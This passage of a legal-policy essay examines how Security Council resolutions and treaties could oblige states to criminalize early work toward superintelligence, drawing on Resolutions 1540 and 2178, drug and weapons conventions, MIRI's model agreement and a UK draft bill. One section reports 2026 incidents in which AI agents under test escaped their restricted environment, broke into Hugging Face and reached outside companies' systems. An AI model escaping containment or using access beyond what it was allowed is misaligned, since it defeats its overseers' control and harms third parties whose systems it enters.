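If the Council copied this footnote into a resolution on superintelligence, a company with a government licence to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) would argue that it was acting under the lawful authority of a state, and that the resolution therefore did not require anyone to stop it. One could reply that the licence does not make the company an agent of the state, just as a driving licence does not make a motorist one. The authority might also not be "lawful" if the state had signed a treaty against the activity. But a government that wanted to protect its leading laboratory would pick the reading that exempted the laboratory, and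 there might be no court with the power to correct the government.

Because the footnote refers to the authority of "any" state, a company licensed by one country could build a data centre in another and claim to be acting under the first country's authority. The host country could still ban the work, but the resolution arguably would not require it to.

Copying Resolution 1540's definition of a non-State actor could also exempt licensed companies. A company in a country without AI licensing has no state authority to cite, so its government would have to prohibit its work, while a licensed company could do the same work in a neighbouring country. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for the licensing of frontier AI when he addressed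 the Council in September 2026. Under the copied definition, such licences would put the most capable laboratories outside the resolution.

A company that defies a ban is much easier to classify. If it goes ahead with a training run that its country's law forbids, it has no state authority for that run and is a non-state actor. The same is true of a licensed company that exceeds the limit in its licence. In either case, the government would have to enforce the prohibition and could not support the project, which might rule out selling the company electricity from a state-owned utility.

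Drafters could avoid most of this trouble by using the Chemical Weapons Convention's phrase "natural and legal persons", which has no exception for people with official permission. The permanent members would then have to accept limits on their own companies, which Resolution 1540 did not require of them in 2004.

### Is the Council a legislature?

Before 2001, the Security Council had taken some unusual measures, such as setting up war crimes tribunals and drawing a border, but its measures related to particular conflicts (Marschik, *The Security Council as World Legislator?*, 2005). Resolution 1373 then imposed general duties against terrorism on every state, and Resolution 1540 did something similar for weapons. In *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst called Resolution 1540 another "legislative" resolution in a field where states usually settle the rules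 among themselves.

Talmon (2005) wrote in *The Security Council as World Legislature* that it was revolutionary to claim the Council had become a lawmaker for the world, because the accepted view had long been that no international legislature existed. He still thought the Council could lay down general rules if they were needed to keep the peace and proportionate to the threat.

Joyner (2007), in *Non-proliferation Law and the United Nations System*, thought the Council had gone too far. In his view, Chapter VII is for enforcement, and the Charter deals with rules on armaments elsewhere. Under Article 26, the Council draws up plans and submits them to the member states, and Article 11 gives the General Assembly a role too. By acting under Chapter VII, the Council took for itself a role it was supposed to share.

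Governments had raised the same complaint before the vote. More than a third of UN members took part in an open debate on 22 April 2004, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. India warned that lawmaking by the Council could upset its balance with the General Assembly, where every state has a vote. Indonesia maintained that states take on legal obligations voluntarily. Pakistan doubted that a body dominated by five nuclear powers should supervise other countries' weapons policies. Switzerland would accept Council legislation only in exceptional circumstances and when the need was urgent.

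Six days later all 15 members, including Pakistan, voted in favour (UN Security Council, 2004). By then the sponsors had made concessions. *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan, 2005) describes how the text changed from a plan for countering proliferation into a narrower code of conduct that the permanent members could agree on. China, for example, had a reference to intercepting shipments removed. The final text also protects states' existing rights under the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties.

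Defenders of the resolution reply that members consented in advance, since the Charter they signed lets the Council decide what threatens the peace and leaves open which peaceful measures it may order. They can also point out that nearly every state, including those that objected, has since reported to the Council on its laws, which looks a lot like acceptance. Hou (2022), in *Legitimatizing UN Security Council as Legislator*, defends the practice on constitutional and political grounds but complains that lawyers tend to decide by gut feeling which resolutions count as legislation.

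The defenders probably have the stronger legal argument, because the Charter's wording is broad and no court routinely reviews the Council's findings. The complaint about fairness is harder to answer, and it would be harder still for AI. In 2004 most states did not want private groups to make nerve gas, so the resolution required little of them beyond paperwork. Limits on AI research might require them to give up a great deal, and the two countries furthest ahead would both have a veto over the terms. If those terms also exempted licensed companies, India could reasonably say that the leaders had made their lead permanent.

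The dispute seems to have made the Council cautious. Sijie Wang, a legal scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, denies that the Council has legislative powers and finds that it learned from the reaction to Resolution 1540 and has largely avoided lawmaking resolutions over the past decade. The Council adopted one notable later example, Resolution 2178 on travel for terrorism, in 2014.

### How far states have complied

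A committee of all 15 Council members oversees Resolution 1540. The Council asked states to send the committee a first report by October 2004. By March 2026, 185 of the UN's 193 member states had sent one, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. The 1540 Committee (2025) wrote again in September 2025 to the states that still had not reported.

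A state can report to the Committee without having passed the laws the resolution requires. The Committee finished its latest full review in 2022. Its chair summed up the findings in November 2025, saying that states had made significant progress but that full and effective implementation "remains a long-term task". The Committee keeps a table of each country's measures, which it describes as an aid to implementation and not a test of compliance. There is therefore no official list of countries in breach, and no figure as clear as the OPCW's count of 130 states with complete chemical weapons laws.

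A state that does nothing to implement the resolution also faces few consequences. The Stimson Center calls the resolution's approach collaborative because it includes no sanctions or other enforcement mechanism. The Council could impose sanctions through a separate decision, but that would again require nine votes and no veto.

Resolution 2663, which the Council adopted unanimously in 2022, extended the Committee's mandate by ten years, to 30 November 2032, and requires another full review by December 2027. Preparations for the review have not gone smoothly. The Council had not agreed on a chair for the Committee by the annual briefing in March 2026, so the United States gave the briefing as that month's Council president. Only six of the nine expert posts were filled. The UN disarmament office's *1540er* (2026) still reports some useful work, including 26 outreach events and the Committee's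 first technical guide to export controls.

The experts can do little without the Committee's permission, and under its no-objection rule any one of the 15 members can block their proposals. Russia wants to keep the experts under strict direction, while the United States wants the Committee to supervise them less. In November 2025 the United States complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings. The UK government's *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today* demanded an immediate end to anything that hindered the Committee. If a single government can keep experts out of a regional meeting about export controls, a committee with the same rule would have little chance of getting them into an American or Chinese data centre.

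### What the Council has done about AI

Britain organised the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States organised the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). South Korea followed with a high-level debate on 24 September 2025, where Bengio said that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years. The American representative replied that his government would "totally reject" centralized international control and dismissed "so-called 'existential risks'" as a danger to progress, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. On 31 December, Council members Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and security, described in the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

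The discussion became more specific after security incidents involving AI agents in the summer of 2026. Between 9 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stanciuc cites a count of about 17,600 actions by the agents over those five days. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached outside companies' systems during tests. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, gives these incidents as his reason for taking AI to the Council.

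He chaired the meeting on 23 September, the Council's first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Bengio said the agents "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". The permanent members disagreed much more than the witnesses did. The positions below come from Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, and from the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review of the week by a New York University institute.

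| Permanent member | Position on 23 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Fast progress is no reason to pause, and dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" |
| Russia | Each state should decide on its own controls, and talks should be between governments and by consensus |
| China | Countries should cooperate and give equal weight to development and security |
| Britain | Governments must ensure that AI is safe and that AI companies are transparent |
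| France | States should write common rules within the UN and set up a global system of governance |

The Council discussed technology again on 24 November, in a debate on resolving conflicts. Secretary-General António Guterres called for common baselines for frontier AI, a multilateral framework for managing its risks, with independent oversight, and accountability for the companies (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). None of this amounts to a ban or a duty to prosecute people.

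### Could the Council ban superintelligence?

The Council would first have to determine that there is a threat to the peace. It has interpreted that phrase broadly, applying it in 2014 to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. But the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (September 2026) calls the question of when AI meets this test "underdeveloped".

France has argued that AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons easier to get. This argument is the most likely to win votes, because it builds on threats that the Council already recognises. However, it supports rules against misuse, and not necessarily a ban on superintelligence. A model that refused every request for this knowledge would address France's concern but could still escape its developer's control. To justify a ban, the Council would have to find that loss of control is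 itself a threat. The incidents of 2026 are decent evidence that developers cannot always contain their agents, but a break-in at Hugging Face falls far short of a threat to international peace.

A resolution banning superintelligence would also have to pass a vote, and as things stand it would almost certainly fail. In September 2026 President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Gold, 2026, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*). China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026), but that is far from agreeing to imprison its own researchers. Russia might be a third obstacle, since in 2021 it vetoed a resolution on climate change and security that would mainly have made the Council pay more attention to the subject.

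American hostility to global governance does not rule out a similar resolution on AI. The Bush administration rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, but less than three years later it was the main sponsor of Resolution 1540. It objected to the protocol because inspectors would have visited American laboratories, and it supported the resolution because it required other countries to pass laws the United States largely had already. President Bush asked for the resolution in September 2003, and the Security Council adopted it seven months later, which is very fast for arms control. A future administration might see AI in the same way, particularly after a serious accident.

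By the same reasoning, the resolution most likely to pass would leave American and Chinese companies alone. It might require every state to outlaw very large training runs by anyone without a government licence. This would be useful because it would make it harder for a company to escape its own country's rules by moving to a more permissive country. But it would not restrain the laboratories closest to superintelligence. A resolution would cover them only if the United States and China had already agreed to restrain them, and the Council could then extend that agreement to other states.

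If the two powers did agree, a resolution would have one advantage over a treaty, because the Council can change its own rules with a single vote, while treaty amendments can wait years for ratification. Its committees already update sanctions lists, which many countries can put into effect quickly under standing laws. The Council could similarly lower a limit on training computation as algorithms improved. National parliaments would have to pass statutes that automatically adopted each new limit, and some would object on constitutional grounds to letting the Council redefine a crime. Either power could also veto a lower limit once its own companies were close to it.

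The proposals from the 2026 UN debates are more modest. The Center on International Cooperation sees no consensus among the permanent members even for a new committee on AI, and recommends regular briefings and better use of the Council's existing experts. Security Council Report (2026) suggests a working group that would include people from outside government. Others prefer the General Assembly, which has no veto. In 2025 a panel of experts convened by former Assembly presidents proposed a framework convention and an emergency session on artificial general intelligence. The Assembly can recommend such a convention, but states would be free not to join.

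## Which early acts treaties have told states to punish

A 1929 convention calls for prosecuting anyone who obtains a plate for printing false banknotes, even if they never print one. Later treaties and Security Council resolutions cover even earlier acts, and since 2014 every UN member has had to make it a crime to board a plane for terrorist purposes. The earlier the act, the more it resembles something innocent people do every day, so drafters need a way to connect it to the harm. They have done this by targeting tools with no honest use, listing controlled substances, requiring proof of intent, and naming specific activities in the treaty. Most of these methods suit AI work less well than they suit forgery or drug dealing.

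### From nuclear material to a plane ticket

The Nuclear Terrorism Convention of 2005 requires states to punish an act fairly close to the harm. Article 2, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism* (2014), covers anyone who possesses radioactive material, or makes or possesses a device, "with the intent to cause death or serious bodily injury" or substantial damage to property or the environment. Besides uranium and plutonium, the material can be anything radioactive enough to kill or seriously hurt people, including sources that hospitals use to treat cancer. Because the offence depends on intent, a doctor who keeps a caesium capsule to treat patients does not commit it.

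The convention also covers attempts, so someone who tries and fails to buy caesium for a bomb commits an offence. Article 7 requires states to take "all practicable measures" to counter other preparations, changing national law if necessary, but it doesn't require them to make every preparatory step a crime. Article 4 exempts the official activities of a state's armed forces when other international law governs those activities. A superintelligence treaty that copied this exemption might not cover military laboratories.

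The 1929 counterfeiting convention, reprinted in the U.S. State Department's *International Convention for the Suppression of Counterfeiting Currency*, requires states to punish some acts that take place before any false note exists. Article 3 covers the fraudulent "making, receiving or obtaining" of articles "peculiarly adapted" for counterfeiting, such as an engraved banknote plate but not an ordinary printing press. A plate has no honest use outside a mint or a licensed printer, so finding one elsewhere proves most of the case. The clause on attempts comes just before the clause on tools and applies only to "the foregoing acts", so the convention does not require states to punish someone who tries to get a plate and fails.

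The Chemical Weapons Convention bans acts as early as the design stage. Article I, reproduced by FAS, an American research group, forbids states to "develop" chemical weapons or engage in "any military preparations" to use them. The Convention defines neither term, so a court would have to decide when lawful research on toxic substances has become development, and it would look mainly at the purpose of the work.

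National laws differ on whether to punish military preparations. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act makes them a crime if the person intends to use a chemical weapon. The American statute, which the OPCW counts as complete, leaves them out.

Article 36 of the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs (United Nations, 1975) requires states to punish conspiracy, attempts and "preparatory acts and financial operations" connected with drug offences. It does not explain what a preparatory act is. The treaty ties the conduct to the harm by requiring a connection to offences involving the drugs it lists.

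The 1988 successor convention drops the words "preparatory acts", though it keeps attempt and conspiracy. The United Nations illustrates in its official commentary how small the difference between preparation and attempt can be. Someone who asks a dealer for a price, planning to buy if it is low enough, is only preparing. If he makes an offer and the dealer refuses, he may have attempted to buy.

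The 1988 convention also lists some early acts as separate offenses. States must punish people who make, transport or distribute equipment or listed chemicals "knowing that they are to be used" in making illegal drugs. One listed chemical is acetone, a solvent in nail polish remover. Selling it is normally lawful but becomes a crime when the seller knows the buyer will use it to make cocaine.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2178 (2014)* covers the earliest acts. The Council adopted it unanimously on 24 September 2014, when thousands of foreigners were joining Islamic State in Syria and Iraq. Paragraph 6 requires states to have "serious criminal offenses" for people who travel, or attempt to travel, abroad for the "planning, or preparation" of terrorist acts. It therefore covers a man stopped at the departure gate on his way to a meeting where others would begin to plan an attack. It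 also covers someone who pays for his ticket knowing what the trip is for. Resolution 1540 also covers attempts, but its offenses involve weapons, whereas the outward act under Resolution 2178 can be as ordinary as going to an airport.

| Early act | Source of the duty | What connects it to the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Possessing radioactive material | Nuclear Terrorism Convention, 2005 | Intention to kill, injure or cause serious damage |
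| Obtaining a banknote plate | Counterfeiting Convention, 1929 | A special tool, obtained fraudulently |
| Developing a chemical weapon | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | A named activity and its purpose |
| Conspiracy, attempt and preparatory acts | Single Convention, 1961 | A controlled substance |
| Supplying equipment or chemicals | Drug trafficking convention, 1988 | Knowledge of the illegal use |
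| Travelling to plan or prepare terrorism | Resolution 2178, 2014 | Purpose alone |

### What governments did with Resolution 2178

When a law punishes an ordinary act because of its purpose, the law's reach depends heavily on how it defines that purpose. Resolution 2178 does not define terrorism. Martin Scheinin, a Finnish lawyer and former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, objected that this let every government apply the new duty to whatever it called terrorism at home.

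Some of those definitions were very broad. In March 2014 Saudi Arabia's interior ministry had issued rules that treated promoting atheism as terrorism. Under such a definition, a Saudi who flew to London to help organize an atheist conference could count as travelling to prepare a terrorist act.

Human Rights Watch later identified dozens of countries that had passed laws on foreign fighters, and criticized many of these laws for vague offences and weak oversight by judges. Aid workers and journalists worried about being prosecuted themselves, because they travel to the same places as fighters and a prosecutor may have little evidence of what anyone did there.

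Australia responded to the lack of evidence by making it a crime to enter certain areas. Under a 2014 law, anyone who enters or stays in an area that the foreign minister has declared off limits can go to prison for up to ten years. That December, the government declared Syria's Raqqa province off limits while Islamic State controlled it. Prosecutors do not have to prove a terrorist purpose. The exceptions include aid work, journalism and family visits, but the traveller has to produce some evidence that she went only for exempt reasons. Civil liberties groups objected that this made innocent people justify their travel.

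Defenders of these laws replied that people would die if states waited to act. In May 2014 Mehdi Nemmouche, a Frenchman who had been in Syria, shot and killed four people at the Jewish Museum in Brussels. Investigators also could not safely collect evidence in Raqqa. In 2017 Australia's independent monitor of security legislation found the declared-area offence proportionate and recommended keeping it.

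Defenders of the resolution can also point to its preamble, which requires counter-terrorism measures to comply with human rights law and lists failure to comply among the causes of radicalization. Paragraph 5, on preventing recruitment and travel, repeats the requirement, but paragraph 6, which creates the duty to criminalize, does not. On the defenders' view, governments that jailed their critics abused the resolution, and the Council was not to blame.

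That is true of the worst cases, but it does not excuse the omission. The Security Council had described terrorism in some detail ten years earlier, in Resolution 1566, and could have used the same description to limit the new offences. The Council of Europe was more careful when it put the travel offence into a protocol in 2015. The protocol tied the offence to crimes in existing terrorism treaties and allowed states to add conditions their constitutions required.

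A duty to punish preparation for superintelligence would carry the same risk if the treaty left the word undefined. A government could prosecute a university group that released a free model, or a rival of a company it favoured, and claim that it was complying with the treaty.

### Which link AI work offers

No part of an AI project is as clearly meant for a crime as a counterfeiter's banknote plate. The processors that train the most capable models are also used to forecast the weather, search for new medicines and recommend videos. Training code is no better evidence, because a team could use much the same code for a translation system and for something far more dangerous. A forbidden project might differ from a lawful one mainly in how many chips it uses and for how long.

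A treaty could treat advanced chips the way the 1988 convention treats acetone, a common solvent also used to make illegal drugs. Companies could sell and rent out chips freely, but states would punish a cloud provider that knew its customer was planning a forbidden training run. States could instead treat chips as a controlled substance like heroin and require a licence to own many of them, but that comparison is poor because heroin hurts people directly, while a chip does nothing until somebody runs a program on it.

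Even that would worry honest businesses. During the negotiations, some governments feared that the provisions on supply would turn honest traders into criminals and restrict free trade, according to a drafting report by the United Nations (1988). According to the United Nations commentary, the knowledge requirement shows how hard it is to extend criminal law to areas where "lawful commercial activity predominates". Cloud computing is such an area. The knowledge requirement would protect a provider that was deceived, but it works only if the treaty has defined the forbidden run, because otherwise there is nothing definite for the provider to know.

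Intention is also a weak basis for an AI offence. A terrorist with caesium wants to kill people, whereas an AI developer usually wants to sell a useful product and believes it will be safe. A treaty could instead punish the intention to build superintelligence, whether or not the builder meant any harm. This would cover companies that announce the goal, such as Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, and Meta, which set up its Superintelligence Labs in 2025. But companies can change their names and stop announcing the goal.

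Prosecutors could prove some hidden intentions without a confession, because Article 3 of the 1988 convention allows courts to infer knowledge or purpose from "objective factual circumstances". The United Nations commentary also discusses wilful blindness, in which a person "closes his eyes to the obvious". An executive who told his staff not to calculate how capable a model would become might be wilfully blind in this sense. These rules help against people who lie about their plans or avoid learning the truth, but they are little use against someone who honestly thinks her model will fall short of superintelligence.

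The remaining option is to punish a listed activity, such as training a model above a fixed amount of computation without permission. The prosecutor would have to prove that the training run took place, that it exceeded the limit, and that the defendant knew enough about its size, but would not have to prove what the model was for. Logs, electricity bills and chip records could supply most of the evidence.

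Drug law offers a compromise between requiring proof of purpose and setting a fixed limit. The United Nations commentary quotes earlier official advice that states could presume anyone holding more than a small quantity of drugs intends to distribute them. Above a higher limit, the law could bar the defendant from disputing this. An AI statute could presume that a run above a certain size was work toward superintelligence unless the developer proved it was for something else, such as a weather model.

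If the developer could not challenge the presumption, the developer's purpose would no longer matter to the verdict, and the law would in effect ban runs of that size. A legislature should then ban them outright. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), a cannabis smuggling case, the European Court of Human Rights held that states must keep presumptions of guilt within reasonable limits. Most courts would probably accept a clear ban more readily than a fiction about what the defendant intended.

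A computation limit would criminalize some harmless runs, and it would not cover a researcher who works out a much more efficient training method on a whiteboard. Covering that researcher would require a list of forbidden research topics, which would come much closer to banning speech. The current AI drafts set different limits, and some also restrict research, but a limit on training is still the most usable link AI offers. The offences based on knowledge and intention could then apply to people who help with an illegal run or try to conceal one.

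### Safeguard clauses

A safeguard clause makes a duty to criminalize subject to a state's constitution or basic legal principles. It matters most for early acts, because countries disagree more about whether those should be crimes. They agree that selling heroin should be a crime, for example, but not on whether two people who only talk about selling it have committed a crime.

The 1961 drug convention has two such clauses. The first makes the duty to punish production and sale subject to each state's "constitutional limitations". The second, which covers conspiracy, attempts and preparatory acts, is wider because it also refers to the state's "legal system and domestic law". Read literally, the second clause would let a government escape the duty by citing any ordinary statute that conflicted with it. The UN's commentary supports a narrower reading, limited to basic legal principles and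 widely applied concepts, but the text is hard to interpret.

In the 1980s governments disagreed about how much of this flexibility to keep. According to the United Nations (1988) drafting report, some wanted no limiting words because they thought states should adjust their laws to the treaty. Others expected constitutional difficulties, and several pointed out that conspiracy was not a universally accepted legal concept. An intermediate group wanted the clause to vary from one provision to another. The report also records a suggestion to attach a clause to only one of the subparagraphs.

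The final text is close to that compromise. States must punish trafficking, the supply of equipment and money laundering without exception. For conspiracy, attempts, public incitement and possessing equipment, each state's duty is "subject to its constitutional principles and the basic concepts of its legal system". The United Nations commentary gives freedom of expression as one reason for this qualification, and notes that some countries regard punishing a mere agreement as an attack on a fundamental freedom. On possession, governments worried about honest buyers, because someone who buys a machine innocently, later learns that it will be used to make drugs, and keeps it has committed the offence.

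Organizing, managing or financing trafficking could count as participation in a crime, which the safeguard clause covers. Instead of leaving these acts in the optional group, the negotiators listed them separately among the mandatory offences, so a country that rejects conspiracy must still punish people who finance trafficking. Countries must also make these acts "criminal offences". According to the United Nations commentary, administrative offences would not be enough, although the OPCW accepts administrative penalties under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

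It is hard to tell how many states ratified because of these clauses. The 1961 convention as amended has 186 parties, according to the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961, as Amended by the Protocol*, but the 1988 convention has about as many, even though its core duties are stricter. The UN Secretariat had already said that it knew of no constitution that would stop a state from carrying out the relevant duties in the 1961 text, and the United Nations commentary concludes that the clause was "almost certainly unnecessary" there. The clause probably mattered more for the disputed offences. For example, Colombia's Constitutional Court struck down penalties for possessing a personal dose of drugs in 1994, and Colombia could rely on the safeguard clause in the 1988 convention's provision on personal use.

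States can still face constitutional problems when a treaty omits the safeguard clause. The 1929 counterfeiting convention has no such clause, and ratifying it implied that a state's laws already complied. Switzerland had no national criminal code at the time and declared that it could not accept the penal clauses until it had decided whether to adopt one. Its code came into force in 1942. When the United States ratified the Genocide Convention in 1988, it added a reservation that nothing in the treaty required action its Constitution prohibited. Several European governments objected because the reservation left the extent of America's duties unclear.

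A safeguard clause in a superintelligence treaty would help most with the United States. The Supreme Court made clear in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights, and a ban on publishing AI research would raise serious free speech problems. The Senate would be unlikely to approve a treaty that ignored those problems. Since the treaty would achieve little without the United States, losing some of the early offences might be acceptable. A clause in the text would also be more predictable than separate reservations by each country.

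The argument against an exception clause is that early acts are nearly all a superintelligence treaty would cover. States that don't criminalize conspiracy under a drug treaty can still punish traffickers, but prosecution would be of little use once someone had built a superintelligence. The countries with the leading AI laboratories would also have the most to gain from an exception. Each state would usually be the first judge of what its own constitution allowed, so a government under pressure from its AI companies could avoid criminalizing these acts by citing basic legal concepts it had never recognized before.

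Drafters can answer much of this objection by copying the structure of the 1988 convention. The duties to punish unlicensed training above the limit, and to punish people who organize or finance it, should have no safeguard clause. These offences do not depend on conspiracy law and have little to do with publishing ideas. A narrow safeguard clause could cover conspiracy, incitement and any offence of publishing research. A state that relied on it should have to tell the other parties which offences it had not created and which constitutional rule prevented it. Some dangerous research would remain lawful in some countries, which is a real drawback, but the United States would probably reject a treaty that required it to imprison people for publishing papers.

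## Writing the duty into a superintelligence treaty

None of the three leading drafts against superintelligence would expressly oblige states to criminalize early work toward it. MIRI's model agreement requires governments to penalize forbidden research, but the penalties need not be criminal. The British bill would create serious crimes in Britain and require ministers to seek a treaty, but its list of what the treaty should contain does not include criminal law. According to its sponsors' summary, the American bill combines domestic prison sentences with a general policy of pursuing agreements with other countries. Negotiators who wanted the duty would have to write it themselves, though they could borrow much of the language from these texts.

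### MIRI's model agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text of MIRI's agreement with notes on each article. In Article I, each party promises to keep superintelligence from being built and not to engage in or permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). MIRI wanted the promise to cover people who build a superintelligence by accident, whereas the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which MIRI cites as a precedent, covers only lasers specifically designed to blind.

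Many legislatures copied Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention into their criminal codes, but they could not simply do the same with this promise, because a researcher cannot know whether a new training method "materially" advances toward something nobody has seen. MIRI partly deals with this by limiting the phrase to activities described elsewhere in the agreement, so the articles on training and research determine what it covers in practice.

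Article II defines superintelligence as AI so far above human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No prosecutor could prove that a model meets this definition, at least not in time. Article II(2)(a) avoids this problem by requiring the parties to presume that AI development was aimed at superintelligence if it breaks the limits in Article IV and the treaty's technical body has not authorized it.

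The main limit is the ban on training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. For further training of a model that existed before the agreement, the ban starts at 10<sup>23</sup>. Developers have already released the files of many powerful models, and governments can't realistically stop people from using them, but a lower limit may let governments stop major modifications. Between 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and the ban threshold, a state must report each run in advance, with all the code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it in writing at the site. The run may use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can make exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10<sup>24</sup>.

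Article VIII restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, on training methods that evade monitoring, and on faster or cheaper AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, remains unrestricted. A division of the technical body sorts the restricted topics into "Controlled" research, which states must monitor, and "Banned" research, which they must prevent. States also may not fund, teach, publish or host banned research, partly so that nobody can escape the ban by dividing a project among countries.

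According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could match a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today while using less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the level below which nobody has to report anything. The closest American precedent for the research ban is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private person. The courts have not settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

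Article IX(1)(b) requires each party to have a domestic agency that penalizes restricted research, in proportion to the violation and severely enough to deter, and to change its statutes if the agency needs new powers. It doesn't require the penalties to be criminal. Giving the task to an agency slightly suggests that they would not be, since in most countries an agency can fine a company or withdraw its licence but only a court can send someone to prison. MIRI's notes, which unlike the article would not bind governments, suggest that penalties may need to be severe and mention the prison terms in the Atomic Energy Act.

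A second, more surprising gap is that Article IX requires penalties for restricted research but not for training runs. Article IV requires states to "ban and prohibit" runs above the limits, but it doesn't require them to punish violations. A company could exceed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP a hundredfold using only old, well-known methods, and it might not be doing any restricted research. Most legislatures would probably attach a penalty to the ban anyway, but the treaty ought to require one, because exceeding the limits is the easiest offence in the agreement to prove.

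MIRI's light touch is defensible. Scher and colleagues expect that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so cutting off funding and publication would already have a large effect. They also cite a programme that kept former Soviet weapons scientists employed in peaceful work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. Good jobs for a few hundred people would be cheap. But neither these incentives nor a fine would do much to deter an executive who expected superintelligence to make her company the richest in history, so the threat of prison matters most for someone like her.

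### Sixteen chips for a week or for two years

Suppose a start-up in Toronto owns sixteen H100s, a common Nvidia chip for training AI, and Canada has joined the agreement. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each chip can perform 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, so at full use the sixteen together perform

16 × 990 × 10<sup>12</sup> = 1.584 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second.

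Dividing 10<sup>22</sup> by this rate gives about 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Reaching 10<sup>24</sup> takes a hundred times as long, or two years. Real training never uses chips at full capacity, but Scher and colleagues get the same times by assuming 50% utilization at 8-bit precision, which makes an H100 about twice as fast. The start-up gains nothing by using 8-bit operations, because the agreement counts each one as a full operation.

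| Size of the run | Time on 16 H100s | What the agreement requires |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Up to 7.3 days | No report and no approval |
| Above 10<sup>22</sup> | More than 7.3 days | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only |
| Above 10<sup>23</sup>, on a model older than the agreement | More than 73 days | Ban |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | More than 2 years | Ban for any model, unless the technical body makes an exception |

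Sixteen is also the largest group of these chips that anyone may keep outside a declared and monitored facility. The start-up can therefore train a model for six days without telling anyone. If it wants to train for nine days, Canada must send the code and data to the technical body beforehand, and inspectors from two foreign governments must come to the office.

Suppose the founder runs the chips for nine days and tells nobody. She has broken the monitoring rule, but it is unclear whether she has also violated "the limits described in Article IV". If she has, the presumption in Article II(2)(a) applies, and she is presumed to be trying to build a machine that could destroy humanity because of two extra days of computing. This would be absurd, since MIRI itself says that models of this size have so far appeared innocuous. The presumption should apply only above the thresholds of the two bans.

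Hardly anyone would spend two years on the larger run. It would take a week with 1,600 chips, which would cost about $50 million at the same price. Those chips would have to be in a declared facility, so a prosecutor could often prove a hidden data centre as well as an illegal run.

In the slow version, drafters have to decide when the crime takes place. If it takes place only when the run passes 10<sup>24</sup>, police who discover the project in its first month have to wait almost two years to charge anyone. Making it an offence to begin a run that one plans to take past the limit would solve this. The prosecutor would need evidence of the plan, but developers usually decide the size of a run in advance and write it down.

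### The British bill

ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, with helping to write the British text. ControlAI had posted a full 42-clause draft by May 2026, and MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported the bill's publication on 7 September, the day before Alex Sobel presented it. The May draft defines superintelligence by an AI system's "capabilities", whereas Pinsent Masons quoted the September definition with "capability". That difference is trivial, but other wording may also have changed between May and September.

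Under clause 3, a superintelligence is an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise, evade or defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This threshold is much lower than MIRI's. A program that could disable every police force's communications might qualify, even if it could do nothing else.

Clause 7 makes it a crime to engage intentionally in activities designed to develop a superintelligence or facilitate its development. Facilitating includes any work designed to materially improve a "precursor skill". The bill names four: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology, in each case without meaningful human direction. It is no defence that the work was meant to be beneficial or that the company followed a voluntary safety code.

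Read literally, the bill covers a London hedge fund that improves its automated trading system. The system controls financial assets without human direction, the fund is deliberately making it better at this, and it is no defence that investors benefit. The fund's lawyers would reply that a skill counts as a precursor only if improvement in it is reasonably regarded as a sign of approaching superintelligence, and that the Home Secretary's regulations could exclude ordinary trading. They would probably win, but a bill that carries a life sentence should be clear enough that the fund doesn't need this argument.

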